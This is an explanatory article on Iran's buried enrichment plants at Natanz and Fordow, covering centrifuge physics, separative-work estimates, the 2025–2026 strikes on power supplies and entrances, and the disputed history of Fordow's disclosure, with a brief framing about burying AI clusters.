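# Fordow: Iran's buried enrichment plant, the 2025 bunker-buster strikes, and what they imply for burying AI clusters

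## How uranium enrichment works and what burial protects it from

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built in tunnels under a mountain near the city of Qom so that it would survive an air attack. In June 2025 the United States dropped its largest conventional bombs on it, and officials and analysts still disagree about what they achieved. On 19 November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran had still not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects declared nuclear sites, back into any of the facilities bombed in June 2025.

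Iran has buried parts of its nuclear programme in several ways. Natanz has large halls under fairly shallow cover, Fordow lies under a mountain, tunnels near Isfahan are used for storage, and at Pickaxe Mountain, close to Natanz, Iran has dug deeper still. These four sites are some of the best evidence on how far rock protects an industrial programme from modern air power. They are also relevant to the newer question of whether a government could protect an AI cluster (a large set of AI chips networked to train or run models as one system) in the same way. A cluster needs far more electricity and cooling than a hall of centrifuges, so the comparison has to start with what a centrifuge plant does and how little of either it needs.

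### Centrifuges and cascades

Uranium comes out of the ground as a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. It is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.71% uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual that Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared for IAEA inspectors. Uranium-235 does most of the fissioning in a reactor or a uranium bomb, and enrichment means raising its share. Most power reactors run on fuel with 2–5% uranium-235. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium has roughly 90%.

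The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in weight. A conversion plant first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when gently warmed. The gas is fed into a centrifuge, a hollow upright cylinder that an electric motor spins at very high speed inside an airless casing. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation along the length of the rotor strengthens the effect by carrying the enriched gas to one end and the depleted gas to the other, where fixed tubes draw off the two streams.

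Engineers measure how well a machine separates the isotopes by its separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. Whitaker's illustration uses a factor of 1.5, which is respectable but far too low for one machine to make reactor fuel. Each machine also passes very little gas. Plants therefore connect centrifuges side by side in stages to get enough flow, and connect the stages one after another in a cascade to get enough enrichment. Each stage sends its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one. With a factor of 1.5, about ten stages take natural uranium to 3% uranium-235. Gaseous diffusion, the older method that pushed the gas through porous barriers, has a factor of about 1.004 and needs hundreds of stages.

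### Separative work, and why 60% is nearly the end

Plants and products differ too much to compare by counting machines, so the industry uses the separative work unit, or SWU. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes separative work as the number of centrifuges, multiplied by the time they run and by the separative power of each. The amount that a given job requires follows from a formula:

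S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of the product, the waste and the feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The function V is zero for an equal mix of the two isotopes and climbs steeply as a material approaches either pure isotope, so S measures how far the plant has separated the feed into two different materials. S is in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU. According to an MIT text on the formula, S is proportional to the total flow through an ideal cascade, and therefore to the energy and capital that the separation requires.

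More than two-thirds of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to 60% is done by the time it reaches 5%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 60% uranium and discards waste at 0.3%. It needs about 145 kg of natural uranium and 125 SWU. That kilogram contains as much uranium-235 as 12 kg of 5% fuel, which would take about 86 SWU to make.

Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes very little additional work. The IAEA calculated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before the June 2025 attacks. Goldston estimates that producing this stock took about 55,330 SWU and that raising all of it to 90% would take only 564 more, so by his figures 99% of the work was already done.

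The reason is that the amount of material shrinks as enrichment proceeds. If the waste contained 0.3% uranium-235, Iran would have needed some 64 tonnes of natural uranium for that stock, and the early stages had to process all of it. At 60%, only 441 kg is left to process. Wald, writing in the *Breakthrough Journal*, compares how many parts in 141 are uranium-235 at each level: one in natural uranium, about seven in low-enriched fuel, about 85 in Iran's material, and 127 in weapons-grade uranium. By 60%, the plant has already removed more than 139 of the roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 that came with each atom of uranium-235, so little remains to be removed even though the gap between 85 and 127 looks wide.

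The 99% figure depends on how much uranium-235 operators leave in the waste from the last step, but under any sensible assumption, nearly all the work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. Goldston's 564 SWU for the last step fits the formula if operators leave the waste at 20% uranium-235, which is wasteful. Stripping the waste down to the natural level would raise the figure to about 1,200 SWU, still only about 2% of the total. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* puts the share of work done by 60% more loosely, at "over 90%". The last step may not even be necessary, since Lyman (2025) argues in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment* that uranium at 60% is usable in a weapon as it is.

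The last step also needs little machinery and power, which makes enrichment well suited to a tunnel. Goldston puts the capacity of a cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, a stronger model than Iran's older IR-1, at 912 SWU a year. Starting from 60% enriched uranium, one such cascade could produce enough weapons-grade material for a bomb every 25 days. Whitaker puts the electricity use of centrifuge plants in general at about 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with 2,400 for gaseous diffusion. At that rate the cascade would draw a little over ten kilowatts, about as much as four or five electric kettles. Iran's machines are probably less efficient than commercial ones, and a real plant also has to run pumps, cooling and lighting, but even several times that load would be modest. A centrifuge cascade also reaches steady operation within about an hour of starting, while a diffusion plant takes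 10 to 40 days.

### Overburden, portals and shafts

An underground hall's overburden is the thickness of rock or soil between its roof and the surface. Under a mountain, the overburden is greatest beneath the summit and shrinks to nothing at the tunnel mouth, so a single published depth for a site may describe only its best-protected part.

A portal is the surface entrance of a tunnel. A ventilation shaft is a passage, often vertical, that carries fresh air into the hall or stale, warm air out of it. Every working plant needs openings because people, machines, air and electricity all have to get in. The mountain gives less protection at each opening than the overburden suggests, and the surface end of the opening is usually visible from above.

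### Hardening, hiding and spreading out

Rock helps shield a facility by putting mass between it and the bomb, even after the attacker learns exactly where the facility is. Hiding a facility is cheaper while the secret lasts, but a single defector or satellite image can expose it for good. A programme can also spread its work over several sites so that no single strike stops all of it. This helps even when each site is poorly protected, provided that the attacker misses at least one or the surviving sites can do the work of those lost.

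Iran relied on concealment as well as rock to protect its enrichment plants, at least at first. Natanz and Fordow both began in secret, and the IAEA learned of each only when outsiders were exposing it or about to. Iranian officials give only the threat of attack, which was real, as the reason for building underground. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports the latest such statement, from Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. He said on 29 November that all of Iran's nuclear facilities had been under IAEA supervision, and that Iran had built some of them underground because the United States and Israel threatened to attack.

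Burial and dispersal also make secrecy harder. Digging into a mountain produces spoil heaps, roads and portals that are hard to hide. Each additional site adds buildings, shipments and people who know about it, which raises the chance of discovery. Better centrifuges reduce this problem because, as Iran Watch points out, more powerful machines allow secret sites to be smaller and easier to hide. A single IR-6 cascade could take the entire 60% stock in Goldston's analysis to weapons-grade in seven to eight months. Goldston thinks it credible that Iran already has one or more such cascades in an unknown location, because the IAEA has been unable to monitor centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021. He infers this from what inspectors cannot rule out and does not claim that anyone has found such a cascade.

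### Destruction, functional defeat and delay

Physical destruction means wrecking or collapsing the underground hall and its equipment. Functional defeat means stopping the facility from working by cutting its power, air, cooling or access, whether or not the hall is breached. If bombs collapse every entrance to a plant, the centrifuges inside may be undamaged and still enrich nothing, because nobody can reach them. A strike can also cause physical destruction without functional defeat, if it wrecks half the cascades but leaves the rest able to run.

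Deep rock protects well against destruction but much less well against functional defeat. However, crews can clear a portal and lay a new cable, so functional defeat lasts only until the repairs are done, unless the attacker is able and willing to strike again.

Delay is the time an attacked programme needs to regain the capability it would otherwise have had. It depends on the whole programme, so destroying a building can cause very little delay if the important material was somewhere else.

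Iran would have far more enrichment work left to do if a strike destroyed its uranium than if it destroyed its centrifuges. If a strike destroyed every centrifuge in the known plants but left the 60% uranium intact and accessible to Iran, about 1% of the enrichment work for weapons-grade material would remain, and one surviving or newly built cascade could do it. If the strike instead destroyed the uranium and spared the centrifuges, replacing the stock from natural uranium would take one IR-6 cascade about 61 years, or ten cascades about six. It would take less time if Iran still had its lower-enriched uranium to use as feed.

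Published estimates therefore vary widely. Iran Watch estimates that enriching to weapons-grade could take less than a month if most of the material and some centrifuges are recoverable, and several years if little or nothing is. Neither figure includes the time to set up new sites, install cascades or turn the uranium into a warhead. Expertise is also harder to destroy than machines. In *The U.S. War on Iran*, written during the 2026 war, the Arms Control Association, which opposed the war, expected Iran to keep its nuclear expertise and probably key materials too. Surviving experts could rebuild the program, which limits how long bombing can delay it, though the government may choose not to rebuild under the threat of more bombs.

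### Timeline

- August 2002: The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, reveals the secret plant at Natanz.
- September 2009: The leaders of the United States, France and Britain reveal that Iran is building Fordow.
- July 2015: Iran and six other countries conclude a nuclear deal that caps Iranian enrichment at 3.67%.
- May 2018: President Donald Trump withdraws the United States from the deal; Iran later raises its enrichment level, reaching 60% in April 2021.
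- 13–24 June 2025: Israel, joined by the United States, bombs Iran in the Twelve-Day War and destroys or badly damages every known enrichment plant except one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel attack Iran again and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei; Iran fires on Gulf states and blocks the Strait of Hormuz.
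- 8 April 2026: Pakistan helps to broker a ceasefire, as the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* recounts; five days later the US Navy begins a blockade of Iranian ports.
- 17 June 2026: The United States and Iran sign a memorandum to end the war and lift the blockades, but the ceasefire collapses on 8 July and the US blockade returns within a week.
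- September 2026: The IAEA's board refers Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.
- 1 December 2026: Trump says that the United States no longer needs an agreement and will keep the blockade, and Iranian officials vow to break it, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*; Qatar says that mediation continues.

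## Natanz: a shallow underground plant and its power supply

Natanz is Iran's largest enrichment site and the least deeply buried of the four. *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* calls its underground halls the "workhorse" of Iranian enrichment and counts more than 18,400 centrifuges in them. Albright and Faragasso wrote it for the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank founded by Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector. The Institute put the total for Iran's three declared plants at about 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International, so these halls held more than four-fifths of them. Israel and the United States both dropped penetrating bombs on the halls in June 2025. Israel also cut off their electricity, and the power loss alone may have wrecked thousands of centrifuges.

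### The halls, the pilot plant and their discovery

Natanz has two enrichment plants. The Fuel Enrichment Plant is in the underground halls and enriched uranium to less than 5%. Iran used the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant to test new centrifuge models and to produce uranium enriched to 60%. Some of the pilot plant's cascades were in a surface building and others were underground. Albright and Faragasso estimate that the surface building held about 700 centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* lists eight cascades for the pilot plant, seven of them running at the end of May 2025.

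Builders dug a pit for the underground halls and covered them, so they are protected by concrete and soil rather than mountain rock. The underground plant covers some 100,000 square metres, about 14 football pitches. Two of its three buildings can hold around 50,000 centrifuges, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*, so Iran had filled little more than a third of that capacity.

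Published depths for the underground halls at Natanz differ widely. Nuclear Engineering International's *Natanz strikes continue* puts them up to eight metres down, while Iranian officials have said 40 to 50. Part of the difference is probably due to work in 2004, when Iran reportedly strengthened the roof with reinforced concrete and piled 22 metres of earth on top. If so, the eight-metre figure is for the halls as Iran first built them, and they now have more than 20 metres of cover.

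Iran built Natanz in secret until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. The safeguards rules that then applied to Iran required it to declare a new enrichment plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited in February 2003 and found 160 finished centrifuges and about 1,000 more under construction. Iran thickened the roof in 2004, when secrecy could no longer protect the halls.

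Saboteurs damaged Natanz several times before it was bombed in 2025. Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States reportedly created with Israel's help, made centrifuges spin uncontrollably until they broke, and the Council on Foreign Relations says Iran had to replace at least a thousand. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building on the surface, which Albright and Faragasso attribute to Israel. Iran announced the same year that it would put centrifuge assembly in tunnels under a nearby mountain, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. In April 2021, a day after Iran began feeding gas into new advanced centrifuges, an explosion hit the electricity distribution network at Natanz. Iran's state news agency called it a power failure, and press reports blamed Mossad, Israel's foreign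 intelligence service. The explosion gave Iran four years' warning that the power supply was a weak point.

### The attack on the power supply

Israel attacked Natanz on 13 June 2025, the first day of the Twelve-Day War. The attack destroyed the surface building of the pilot plant, where Iran was making some of its uranium enriched to 60%. It also destroyed an electrical substation, the main power supply building, the emergency power supply and the back-up generators. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, listed this damage on 16 June in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. He added that the agency had no indication of a physical attack on the underground hall, but that the loss of power "may have damaged" the centrifuges there.

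Later that day, Grossi went further in an interview for the BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025). He said that "in great probability" the sudden loss of power had severely damaged the centrifuges, "if not destroyed altogether". He called this an assessment. No inspector had entered the halls since the attack, so he was reasoning from how centrifuges behave when their power fails.

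### Why a power cut can break a centrifuge

The rotor of an IR-1 is about 10 centimetres across and turns roughly a thousand times a second, so its wall moves at over 300 metres per second, close to the speed of sound in air. At that speed, a slight imbalance pulls hard on the bearings. The rotor is also long and thin, and it naturally bends back and forth at certain frequencies. When it turns at one of these frequencies, each revolution adds to the bending, and the vibration grows quickly.

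Many centrifuges, including the IR-1, run faster than at least one of these critical speeds, so their rotors must pass through it when speeding up and again when slowing down. In a planned shutdown, operators first draw the gas out of the machines, then use the drive system to slow the rotors quickly enough that they spend little time near a critical speed.

A sudden power cut takes away that control. The rotors turn in a near-vacuum with very little friction, so they slow down gradually and may stay at a critical speed long enough to bend into the casing and shatter. The vacuum pumps stop too, and uranium hexafluoride still inside can solidify on a cooling rotor and unbalance it. One failure can spread, since pipes connect the machines in a cascade. The BBC describes parts "smashing into each other" and damaging a whole cascade.

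Whether a rotor breaks when its power fails depends on its design, how much gas is inside, and whether valves shut in time to isolate each machine. Grossi's "great probability" is therefore reasonable for a large plant that lost all its power at once, but nobody can derive a count of broken centrifuges from it.

Backup power exists to prevent such crashes. Batteries can power the drives for the seconds before a diesel generator starts, and the generator can then keep the plant running or at least allow an orderly shutdown. This works well when the public grid fails, but is much less useful against an attacker who bombs the generators along with the substation, as Israel did, or who cuts the cables between the generators and the hall. Batteries inside the hall could still have given operators a few minutes to empty the machines and slow them down. Grossi did not mention any such batteries,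 and his judgement that the centrifuges had probably crashed suggests he did not expect an orderly shutdown.

Israel did all of this without penetrating the roof. Another 50 metres of cover would not have protected a substation on the surface. An exposed power supply would be an even greater weakness for an AI cluster.

### Craters over the halls

Evidence that bombs had also struck the underground halls came more slowly, and Israeli accounts differed. On 13 June the Israeli military claimed to have destroyed the underground centrifuges as well as the surface plant. FDD (2025), a US think tank that favours pressure on Iran, reported that an Israeli official told the *Wall Street Journal* the underground facility "may have imploded", based on initial assessments. By 17 June a senior Israeli military official acknowledged that the military was unsure whether it had destroyed the underground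 centrifuges, according to *The Jerusalem Post*.

Albright and Faragasso based their account on commercial satellite images. At first they inferred damage only from the wrecked power supply. An image from 14 June then showed two or three small craters in the soil above the halls, and they concluded that the first attack had probably done substantially more damage than they had thought. An ordinary bomb explodes on contact and leaves a wide crater, while small craters are consistent with a narrow penetrating weapon that directs its blast forward, into whatever lies below. The craters show where the weapons entered the ground, but not whether they reached the halls. Albright and Faragasso would consider the penetrators successful if the centrifuges suffered physical damage beyond what the uncontrolled shutdown caused, which nobody has yet been able to check.

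The IAEA also changed its view. Its *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025), published on 19 June, reported that further analysis of high-resolution images had identified signs of "direct impacts" on the underground halls. A day later, Grossi told the UN Security Council that ground-penetrating munitions appeared to have struck the main hall on 13 June (*IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, 2025). He used the words "seriously damaging" about strikes on the pilot plant's underground cascades, not the main hall. Albright and Faragasso quote the two remarks together, as if both were about the main plant.

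The United States attacked early on 22 June with the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP), a 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) bomb with a heavy steel case, built to penetrate deep into the ground before it explodes. The Pentagon counted two at Natanz, while analysts found a single large hole above the enrichment hall. Albright and Faragasso suggest that the second bomb may have followed the first through the same hole, a "double tap" meant to reach deeper. That would also explain why the Council on Foreign Relations counts only one bomb. Albright and Faragasso conclude that the site is "likely destroyed and knocked out of operation".

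The evidence that the plant stopped working is much stronger than the evidence that the bombs destroyed it. At least one MOP probably did great damage where it struck, because a MOP is far heavier than whatever made the small craters and Natanz has thinner cover than the other sites. But the underground plant covers 100,000 square metres, and the analysts saw one hole. How far the blast travelled depends on the internal walls and where the bomb exploded, which satellite images do not show.

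### What the power cut did and what the bombs did

The loss of power is enough to explain why enrichment stopped on 13 June. This functional defeat would have lasted only until Iran rebuilt the power supply if the rotors had survived, so the important unknown is how many rotors broke.

The timing makes it very hard to say what broke the centrifuges. Israel cut the power and, by the IAEA's account, struck the main hall on the same day, and nobody has published an observation from inside the hall between the two events. The United States bombed it nine days later. Blast and power loss can leave similar wreckage, because either a shock or a critical speed can throw a spinning rotor against its casing. Grossi based his assessment of the damage at Fordow partly on this fragility, citing the size of the bombs and the "extreme(ly) vibration-sensitive nature of centrifuges", according to The Times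 of Israel's *IAEA chief expects ‘very significant damage’ at Iran’s Fordo site*.

Grossi reported radiological and chemical contamination inside the Natanz facility and normal radiation levels outside it. He thought uranium hexafluoride and the compounds it forms with moisture might have spread inside. Some of this could have come from the wrecked pilot plant. Crashed centrifuges or pipes broken by a bomb could each have released more, so the contamination does not show which of these occurred.

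The centrifuges that were not running could provide a better test of whether the bombs or the power cut did the damage. Iran International's *All 14,000 operating cascades at Natanz likely destroyed, IAEA chief says* (2025) reports that only one of the large halls, Hall A, was active before the war, with 82 cascades. The 14,000 in the title must be centrifuges, at about 170 to a cascade. If Albright and Faragasso's count of 18,400 installed machines is also right, some 4,400 were idle when the power failed, and a stationary rotor cannot crash. If inspectors found those machines wrecked, they could blame the bombs. If the idle machines were intact and the running ones wrecked, the power cut would be the likelier cause, although a stationary rotor also withstands shock better than a spinning one.

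No inspector has been able to examine the halls. In September 2025 the IAEA still based its description of them as "extensively damaged" on satellite imagery, according to Iran International's report of an analysis by the Institute. The IAEA and the Institute broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both relied on similar images and on what was already known about the plant.

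### The entrances, March 2026

The 2026 attacks on Natanz began with two strikes on the entrances to its underground halls. Between the afternoon of 1 March and the next morning, the strikes destroyed two personnel entrance buildings and the building covering the only vehicle ramp, according to Khaleej Times' *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026). Albright could not tell whether the United States or Israel was responsible.

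Grossi told the IAEA's board on 2 March that he had no indication of damage to any nuclear installation, but Iran's envoy contradicted him outside the meeting. Albright thought Grossi had probably relied on older images. On 3 March the IAEA confirmed damage to the entrance buildings but detected "no additional impact" on the underground plant, Malay Mail reported.

The plant had been out of action for eight months when its entrances were attacked. The Institute's explanation was that the halls might still contain "recoverable centrifuges" or other useful equipment. Blocking the ramp would make heavy equipment hard to remove, even if the hall below was partly intact. This explanation is only an inference about the attacker's motive, but it fits the possibility that thousands of idle centrifuges survived the power cut.

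Iran reported another attack on 21 March and blamed the United States and Israel. The Israeli military said it was "not aware of a strike", according to Prothom Alo's *Tehran reports strike on nuclear plant*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Israeli media, citing US sources, claimed the attackers had used bunker-busting bombs. In a statement carried by the Washington Examiner's *IAEA says no radiation leaked from Natanz after Iran claims facility was struck* (2026), the IAEA did not name an attacker and said only that nobody had reported a rise in radiation outside the site. The Institute later found little new damage from the 2026 war at the enrichment plants already wrecked in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post.

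Iran does not seem to be hurrying to reopen the halls. CNN found no restoration work at Natanz in satellite images it published in July 2026, although it did find repairs at nearby Pickaxe Mountain, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

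## Why Iran put an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow

Fordow is far smaller than Natanz and far better protected. It lies in tunnels under a mountain about 20 kilometres north of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers directly to Iran's supreme leader. Iran says it wanted a plant that could keep enriching if an enemy bombed Natanz. The United States, Britain and France concluded that Iran wanted a plant that inspectors would never see. Both could be true, because a government that wanted the option of building a bomb would also have good reason to fear an attack.

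### The tunnels

Most outsiders' estimates put Fordow 80 to 90 metres underground. *What is the zone of immunity?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates 80 metres, while Katz, reporting for *The Jerusalem Post* in 2012, put it at close to 100.

Iranian design drawings from before about 2004 show a main hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, according to *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019). The drawings also show traps in the tunnels to catch blast and debris from a bomb exploding at an entrance, so the designers evidently expected an attacker to aim there. *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS just after the June 2025 strikes, reports six tunnel entrances and an area of about 54,000 square feet (5,000 square metres), a twentieth of the area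 of the underground plant at Natanz.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that inspectors who visited in October 2009 also saw a utilities building with transformers and water chillers. The halls needed fresh air too, and the ventilation shafts later became targets.

### Construction and exposure

Iran told the IAEA that it had built several "contingency centers" for various organisations because of growing threats of attack. It said its Atomic Energy Organization received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and only then began to build an enrichment plant there. The IAEA had satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006 onwards. Some member states told the agency that design work on the plant had started in 2006. According to NTI, a US non-profit that tracks nuclear programmes, the United States also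 dates construction to 2006, and the Institute for Science and International Security puts the start between June 2006 and June 2007.

Satellite images could not show what the site was for, because a tunnel looks much the same from above whatever it will hold. Albright and colleagues report that intelligence services in the United States, Britain, France and Israel knew of the site for years but could not agree on its purpose. In late 2007 one of the services noticed work there that looked more like a nuclear project. By early 2009 they had information that Iran was installing cascade piping and measuring equipment, and became confident that the site was a centrifuge plant.

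The US, British and French governments spent that summer preparing a joint briefing for the IAEA. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), Iran had meanwhile learned that the plant was no longer secret. On 21 September Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a new pilot plant to enrich uranium up to 5%, but gave few details. The three governments briefed the agency that week, and on 25 September Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced the plant publicly.

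Most accounts treat Iran's letter as an attempt to disclose the plant before others did, and the timing makes that likely. The US intelligence agencies were more cautious, and gave "We do not know" as their prepared answer in the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* to the question of why Iran had revealed the plant.

### Iran's explanation and the Western reading

Iran gave its reasons in a letter of 28 October 2009. It wrote that enemies had threatened to attack sites including Natanz, so its atomic energy organisation had asked for one of the protected centres to ensure that enrichment "shall not be suspended in the case of any military attack". The bombing of Natanz in 2025 showed that the threat was real. Fear of attack could also partly explain the secrecy, because telling the IAEA about the plant would have meant telling the governments on its board, including the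 United States.

This explanation fits badly with what Iran told inspectors, which was that Natanz would assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment. If an enemy had destroyed Natanz, Fordow would have lost that support and could have replaced broken machines only with spares.

US officials reasoned that if Iran wanted to make weapons-grade uranium, the obvious way was to build a second, hidden plant. Inspectors would notice if Iran made it at Natanz, and expelling them would raise the alarm just as quickly. The officials also argued that Fordow, which Iran was building for about 3,000 centrifuges, was too small to produce fuel commercially but "the right size" for a bomb or two a year. Obama called its "size and configuration" inconsistent with a peaceful programme, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*.

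The intelligence behind these statements supported a narrower claim. The intelligence agencies thought that Fordow gave Iran the option of making weapons-grade uranium in secret, but they did not claim that Iran had decided to do so. They still judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. According to the U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, the civilian atomic energy organisation ran the site, although only its most senior officials knew of it.

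### When Iran had to declare the plant

Code 3.1, a rule that supplements Iran's safeguards agreement, sets when Iran must tell the IAEA about a new plant. The original version, which covered Natanz, set the six-month deadline. In 2003 Iran accepted a revised version that requires a government to declare a plant as soon as it decides to build one. In March 2007 Iran stopped applying the revision and said it was no longer bound by it.

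Iran's letter of September 2009 was early under the original rule, since no uranium had reached Fordow and Iran planned to start the plant in 2011. Under the revised rule it was about two years late, even if Iran decided to build the plant when it says it did. The IAEA held that the revised rule still applied, because a state cannot drop such an arrangement without the agency's consent, and that Iran's silence was "inconsistent with its obligations". Iran's position is hard to defend, because it would let either party cancel on its own what both had agreed.

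US officials also argued that construction had begun before March 2007, while Iran still accepted the duty to declare. This argument works even if Iran was free to withdraw from the revised rule. Iran says it decided to build the plant a few months after renouncing the rule, but images show work at the site in 2006. Iran can answer that the tunnels had another purpose then, and the images cannot rule that out. On 27 November 2009, the IAEA's board urged Iran to clarify the plant's purpose and chronology, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

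### What 3,000 centrifuges could produce

The American argument from size depends on how much separative work 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges can do, which can be estimated from output at Natanz. The IAEA reported that Iran fed 10,395 kg of uranium hexafluoride into the Natanz cascades between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009, and obtained 924 kg of low-enriched product. If the product was enriched to 3.5%, the formula for separative work gives about 2,100 separative work units (SWU), or about 2,250 over a full year. Iran was feeding 3,936 centrifuges at the end of that period, so each did a little under 0.6 SWU a year. At that rate, 3,000 centrifuges would do about 1,700 SWU a year.

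| Task | Work needed | Time for 3,000 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| A year's fuel for one large power reactor | about 100,000 SWU | nearly 60 years |
| 20 kg of 90% uranium, starting from natural uranium | about 3,900 SWU | a little over two years |
| 20 kg of 90% uranium, starting from 3.5% uranium | about 1,100 SWU | about eight months |

The reactor figure is a common rule of thumb for a 1,000-megawatt power plant. The bomb figures come from the formula, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 when enrichment starts from natural uranium and 0.7% when it starts from uranium already enriched to 3.5%. Albright and colleagues assume 15–20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per bomb, so 20 kg is the cautious end of their range.

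US officials made the reactor comparison by counting machines. Iran had designed Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges, to supply one power reactor at Bushehr, and Fordow would hold an eighteenth of that number. This comparison overstates how much of a reactor's needs Fordow could meet, because 54,000 machines at their actual performance would have done only about 31,000 SWU a year, less than a third of what a reactor that size usually needs.

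Fordow was therefore useless as a source of power-reactor fuel by anyone's figures. This does not prove that Iran meant to make a bomb there. The U.S. government accepted that Iran could use a plant of this size for centrifuge research. The size was also reasonable for a protected backup to Natanz, since 3,000 centrifuges could have replaced about three-quarters of those then enriching there. A bomb needs so little separative work that almost any plant worth protecting could produce enough enriched uranium for one.

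Making a bomb in eight months would also have required about 640 kg of uranium already enriched to 3.5%. Natanz had produced nearly twice that by late 2009, but the IAEA had it under surveillance, so Iran would have had to divert it despite the inspectors or obtain enriched uranium elsewhere. Without enriched uranium to start from, Fordow would have needed more than two years per bomb, slower than the US estimate of one or two bombs a year.

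### What the nuclear archive adds

In early 2018 Israel seized a large collection of documents in Tehran about the Amad Plan, Iran's programme in the early 2000s to build five nuclear warheads for missiles. Albright and colleagues found Fordow in these documents under the code name Al Ghadir. A photograph shows the support buildings under construction in 2004 or earlier, and the tunnel plans match the entrances seen in satellite images.

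The most direct evidence of Fordow's purpose is a draft agreement, probably from 2001, between the atomic energy organisation and the defence ministry. It transfers to the ministry the task of enriching uranium from 3% to over 90%, and the atomic energy organisation promises to supply the 3% material. Another document gives the planned output as 45 kg of weapons-grade uranium hexafluoride a year, which contains about 30 kg of uranium. Based on the Natanz figures, 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges starting from 3.5% uranium would produce almost the same amount, about 31 kg a year.

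An early floor plan shows 18 cascades in groups of six, six, four and two. This layout resembles the method of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, whose network supplied Iran with centrifuge designs. Khan's plants enriched uranium in separate steps, with fewer machines at each successive step because less material remained. In the Iranian plan, twelve cascades would probably have enriched uranium from 3% to 20%, four from 20% to 60%, and two from 60% to 90%. When Iran declared the plant in 2009, it listed only 16 cascades, leaving out the two that could have enriched to 90%.

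The archive has nothing on Fordow from after 2003, when Iran scaled back the Amad Plan, so Albright and colleagues rely on what IAEA inspectors saw in October 2009. One of the two halls had piping suited to low-enriched uranium. In the other, workers were removing the cascade pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iran said it was doing this work because it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger autoclaves, the ovens that turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas.

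Some inspectors suspected that Iran had hastily converted a hall designed to enrich uranium from 20% to 90%. Such a hall would need only a small feed area, because highly enriched uranium has to stay in small containers to prevent a chain reaction. A hall for enriching natural uranium would need a larger one. Albright, Pabian and Stricker, in *Summary of Report*, concede that not everyone accepts this conclusion and that some evidence contradicts it, including a cascade drawing, reportedly from 2007, that shows Iran planning to produce low-enriched uranium at Fordow. They suggest that Iran may have prepared the drawing as a cover story. That is possible, but almost any document that favours Iran could be dismissed on the same grounds.

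The IAEA's public report on the visit said that the plant matched the design information Iran had provided, and did not mention the stripped hall. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, called the plant "nothing to be worried about". The IAEA's comprehensive report of May 2025 also left out Fordow's origins in the Amad Plan, although the agency has the whole archive. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) criticised the omission.

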